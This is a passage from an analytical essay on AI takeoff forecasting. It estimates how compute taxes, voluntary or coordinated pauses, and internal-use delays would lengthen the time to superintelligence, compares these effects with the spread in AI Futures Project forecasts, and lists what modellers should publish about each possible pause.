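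A modeller can't assume that an addition will be the same on a different baseline, either in months or as a percentage. The 12-month pause at AC lengthens the shorter takeoff by 29 percent but the longer one by under 6 percent, because the longer takeoff gives the developer years to catch up.

### Sensitivity to compute growth

These results depend on compute doubling every six months. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, or doubling every ten or eleven months. It based that rate on spending, so computing capacity may have grown faster as chips improved. But growth could slow to about that rate if new data centres and chip factories take longer to build.

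The next table keeps the full-speed takeoff at 18 months and changes only the growth of compute:

| Measure | Doubles every 6 months | Grows 2.2-fold a year | Does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent tax on research compute | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 3-month pause at month 15 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 12-month pause at AC | 5.2 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| 12-month pause at month 10 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 |
| The same pause with the tax | 9.3 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
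| 9-month internal-use lag | 7.6 | 9.2 | 12.8 |

If compute does not grow, a pause adds its full length and the 20 percent tax adds 12 percent to a takeoff of any duration. Their combined delay is exactly the sum of the two. The nine-month lag adds more than nine months, since it slows the work on every new model and the developer gets no extra compute to make up for it.

The early pause is the most sensitive to compute growth and the late three-month pause is the least, so a forecaster who is unsure about investment in chips should give a wider range for an early pause than for a late one.

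Slower compute growth would also lengthen the full-speed takeoff. If research is otherwise as productive as in the reference case, compute growth of 2.2-fold a year lengthens it from 18 to 21.7 months. This 3.7-month increase is larger than the effect of either the 20 percent tax or the three-month pause. If a forecaster lowers the growth rate and adds a safety tax in the same update, readers could easily attribute the delay to the tax when it comes mostly from slower compute growth.

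### Pauses that may not happen

If the three-month pause at month 15 has a 30 percent chance of happening, the takeoff has a 70 percent chance of lasting 18 months and a 30 percent chance of lasting 20.6. The mean duration rises by about 0.8 months, to 18.8. The median stays at 18 because the pause is less likely than not.

A 10 percent chance of the 12-month pause at month 10 also gives a mean of 18.8 months, but the two situations are quite different for anyone making plans. The takeoff never lasts longer than 20.6 months in the first, while it has a one in ten chance of lasting 26.5 months in the second, and it doesn't last 18.8 months in either. The median is no better as a summary, since the 12-month pause doesn't change it until the probability of the pause passes 50 percent, at which point the median jumps by 8.5 months.

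A forecast should therefore keep the paused and unpaused cases separate and combine them as a mixture:

P(takeoff lasts at most t) = (1 − p) × P₀(t) + p × P₁(t)

Here p is the probability of a pause, P₀ is the distribution of durations without one, and P₁ is the distribution with one. Readers who disagree about p can put in their own value without rerunning the model. If faster progress makes a pause more likely, a single p isn't enough, and whether the pause happens has to be determined separately in each run of the simulation.

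Real forecasts are also uncertain about the full-speed duration, so a possible pause moves their medians a little. For example, a lognormal distribution with a median of 18 months and a 90th percentile of 3.6 years has a long tail of slow takeoffs. A 30 percent chance of adding about 2.5 months raises its median by 0.8 months, because the delay pushes some durations from just below the old median to above it.

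### Comparison with the spread in forecasts

The medians in the AI Futures Project's published takeoff forecasts differ by nine months, and their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The disagreement is wider outside the group. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophic risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. A few months of safety testing would hardly change the duration of such a takeoff.

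The November forecasts are the latest, but they mostly concern arrival dates. Lifland and colleagues' methods for dating the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, a range of about 16 months. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating AI's effect on research speed against a general index of AI ability gives July or December 2027. A simple model by Davidson predicts that superintelligence will arrive in about a year if software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

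Forecasters also revise their dates by more than most safety measures would move them. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Less than three months later, he and all his co-authors expected it in 2027.

The larger AI Futures Model gives a check on some of the additions. The table compares its results with those of the reference equation:

| Measure | Reference equation | AI Futures Project's estimate |
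|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before internal use | about 3 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2.5 to 3.5 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 5 weeks if all research stops | 2 to 3 days |
| Capability research capped at 15 percent of compute | about 9 months | about a year |

The first three estimates are median delays to TED-AI, and Lifland describes the distributions around them as wide. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, but that effect is small because researchers keep working on everything else. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate how long a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion. The reference figure for the cap assumes a cut from 66 percent of compute, starting at AC.

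Not all of these delays to arrival dates lengthen the takeoff. Lifland's simulated waits begin in January 2027, so they can delay AC as well as TED-AI. The 60- to 90-day wait delays TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months, but it also delays SAR by about two months, so it adds only roughly 1.5 to 3 months between SAR and TED-AI. Adding the full 3.5 to 5 months to takeoff duration would wrongly include any delay before AC.

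Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model up to superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They conclude that the waits Amodei proposes would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Their results support Lifland's, but both used the same model, so any error in it would affect both.

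Modest taxes and short voluntary pauses have small effects compared with this spread. A 20 percent tax, a three-month pause and a 14-day wait each add less than a third of the nine months between the group's medians. If a takeoff lasted 20 months instead of 18, nobody could tell from the duration alone whether a safety measure was the reason.

Longer lags and government pacing have larger effects. A nine-month lag adds almost as much as the gap between the medians, and Gan's 21-month lag adds a year. A coordinated 12-month pause at month 15 adds 10.6 months. The international agreement in *AI 2040* delays superintelligence until 2040, while the group expects SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows down. A forecast that leaves out measures of this size could be badly wrong about the date even if its technical model is right.

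Even a one-year delay is small next to a 90th percentile of 3.6 years or more, but it greatly reduces the chance of a very short takeoff. With the lognormal distribution above, a full-speed takeoff has a 28 percent chance of lasting less than a year. The 20 percent tax lowers this to 24 percent, and a 12-month pause that is certain to happen after AC lowers it to zero. For people who mainly fear a sudden takeoff, this probability is more relevant than the median.

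A safety measure's effect on takeoff duration can be worth estimating even when it is smaller than the spread in the forecast. A modeller can run every simulation twice, with and without the measure, and compare each pair. Most of the uncertainty about the full-speed duration then cancels out, so a model with a spread of years can produce an estimate of two or three days. That precision applies only to the model's behaviour, and the true effect could still be several times larger.

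### What a modeller should publish

Lifland describes pacing proposals by whether they are conditional, what safeguards they require, how they restrict the inputs to AI research, and what someone has to verify. That is a good description of a rule, but a forecast also has to cover how likely the rule is to take effect and what happens afterwards. For each possible pause, a modeller should publish:

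- The baseline condition, including the two milestones, the full-speed duration and how much of today's safety spending it already includes.
- The trigger, with the threshold, the time between tests and anyone who can waive the result.
- The probability that the pause happens, and whether it rises when progress is faster.
- The length, either as a range of months or as the condition for restarting, with any time limit.
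- Compute growth during the pause, and the research share when work resumes.
- Rivals' response, including how far behind they are, whether the same rule binds them and how much of their progress depends on copying the leader.

The modeller should also state any assumption about compliance. Lifland argues that nearly all limits on research inputs, including a delay before internal use, need audited disclosures of how companies use their compute. Otherwise, a company could run a model still under the delay on chips that nobody monitors. A simulation that assumes full compliance gives the most time the rule could add, and weak auditing would reduce that time.

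A complete entry can be short. In one example, the full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months with safety spending at its current share. There is a 10 percent chance of a 12-month pause, triggered when the developer reaches a capability score of 0.21 at month 10. The pause applies to every developer near the frontier, compute keeps doubling every six months, and research restarts at its full share. The forecast is then a 90 percent chance that takeoff lasts 18 months and a 10 percent chance that it lasts 26.5. If the pause did not apply to a rival six months behind, and that rival kept its pace, takeoff in the pause case would last 24 months.
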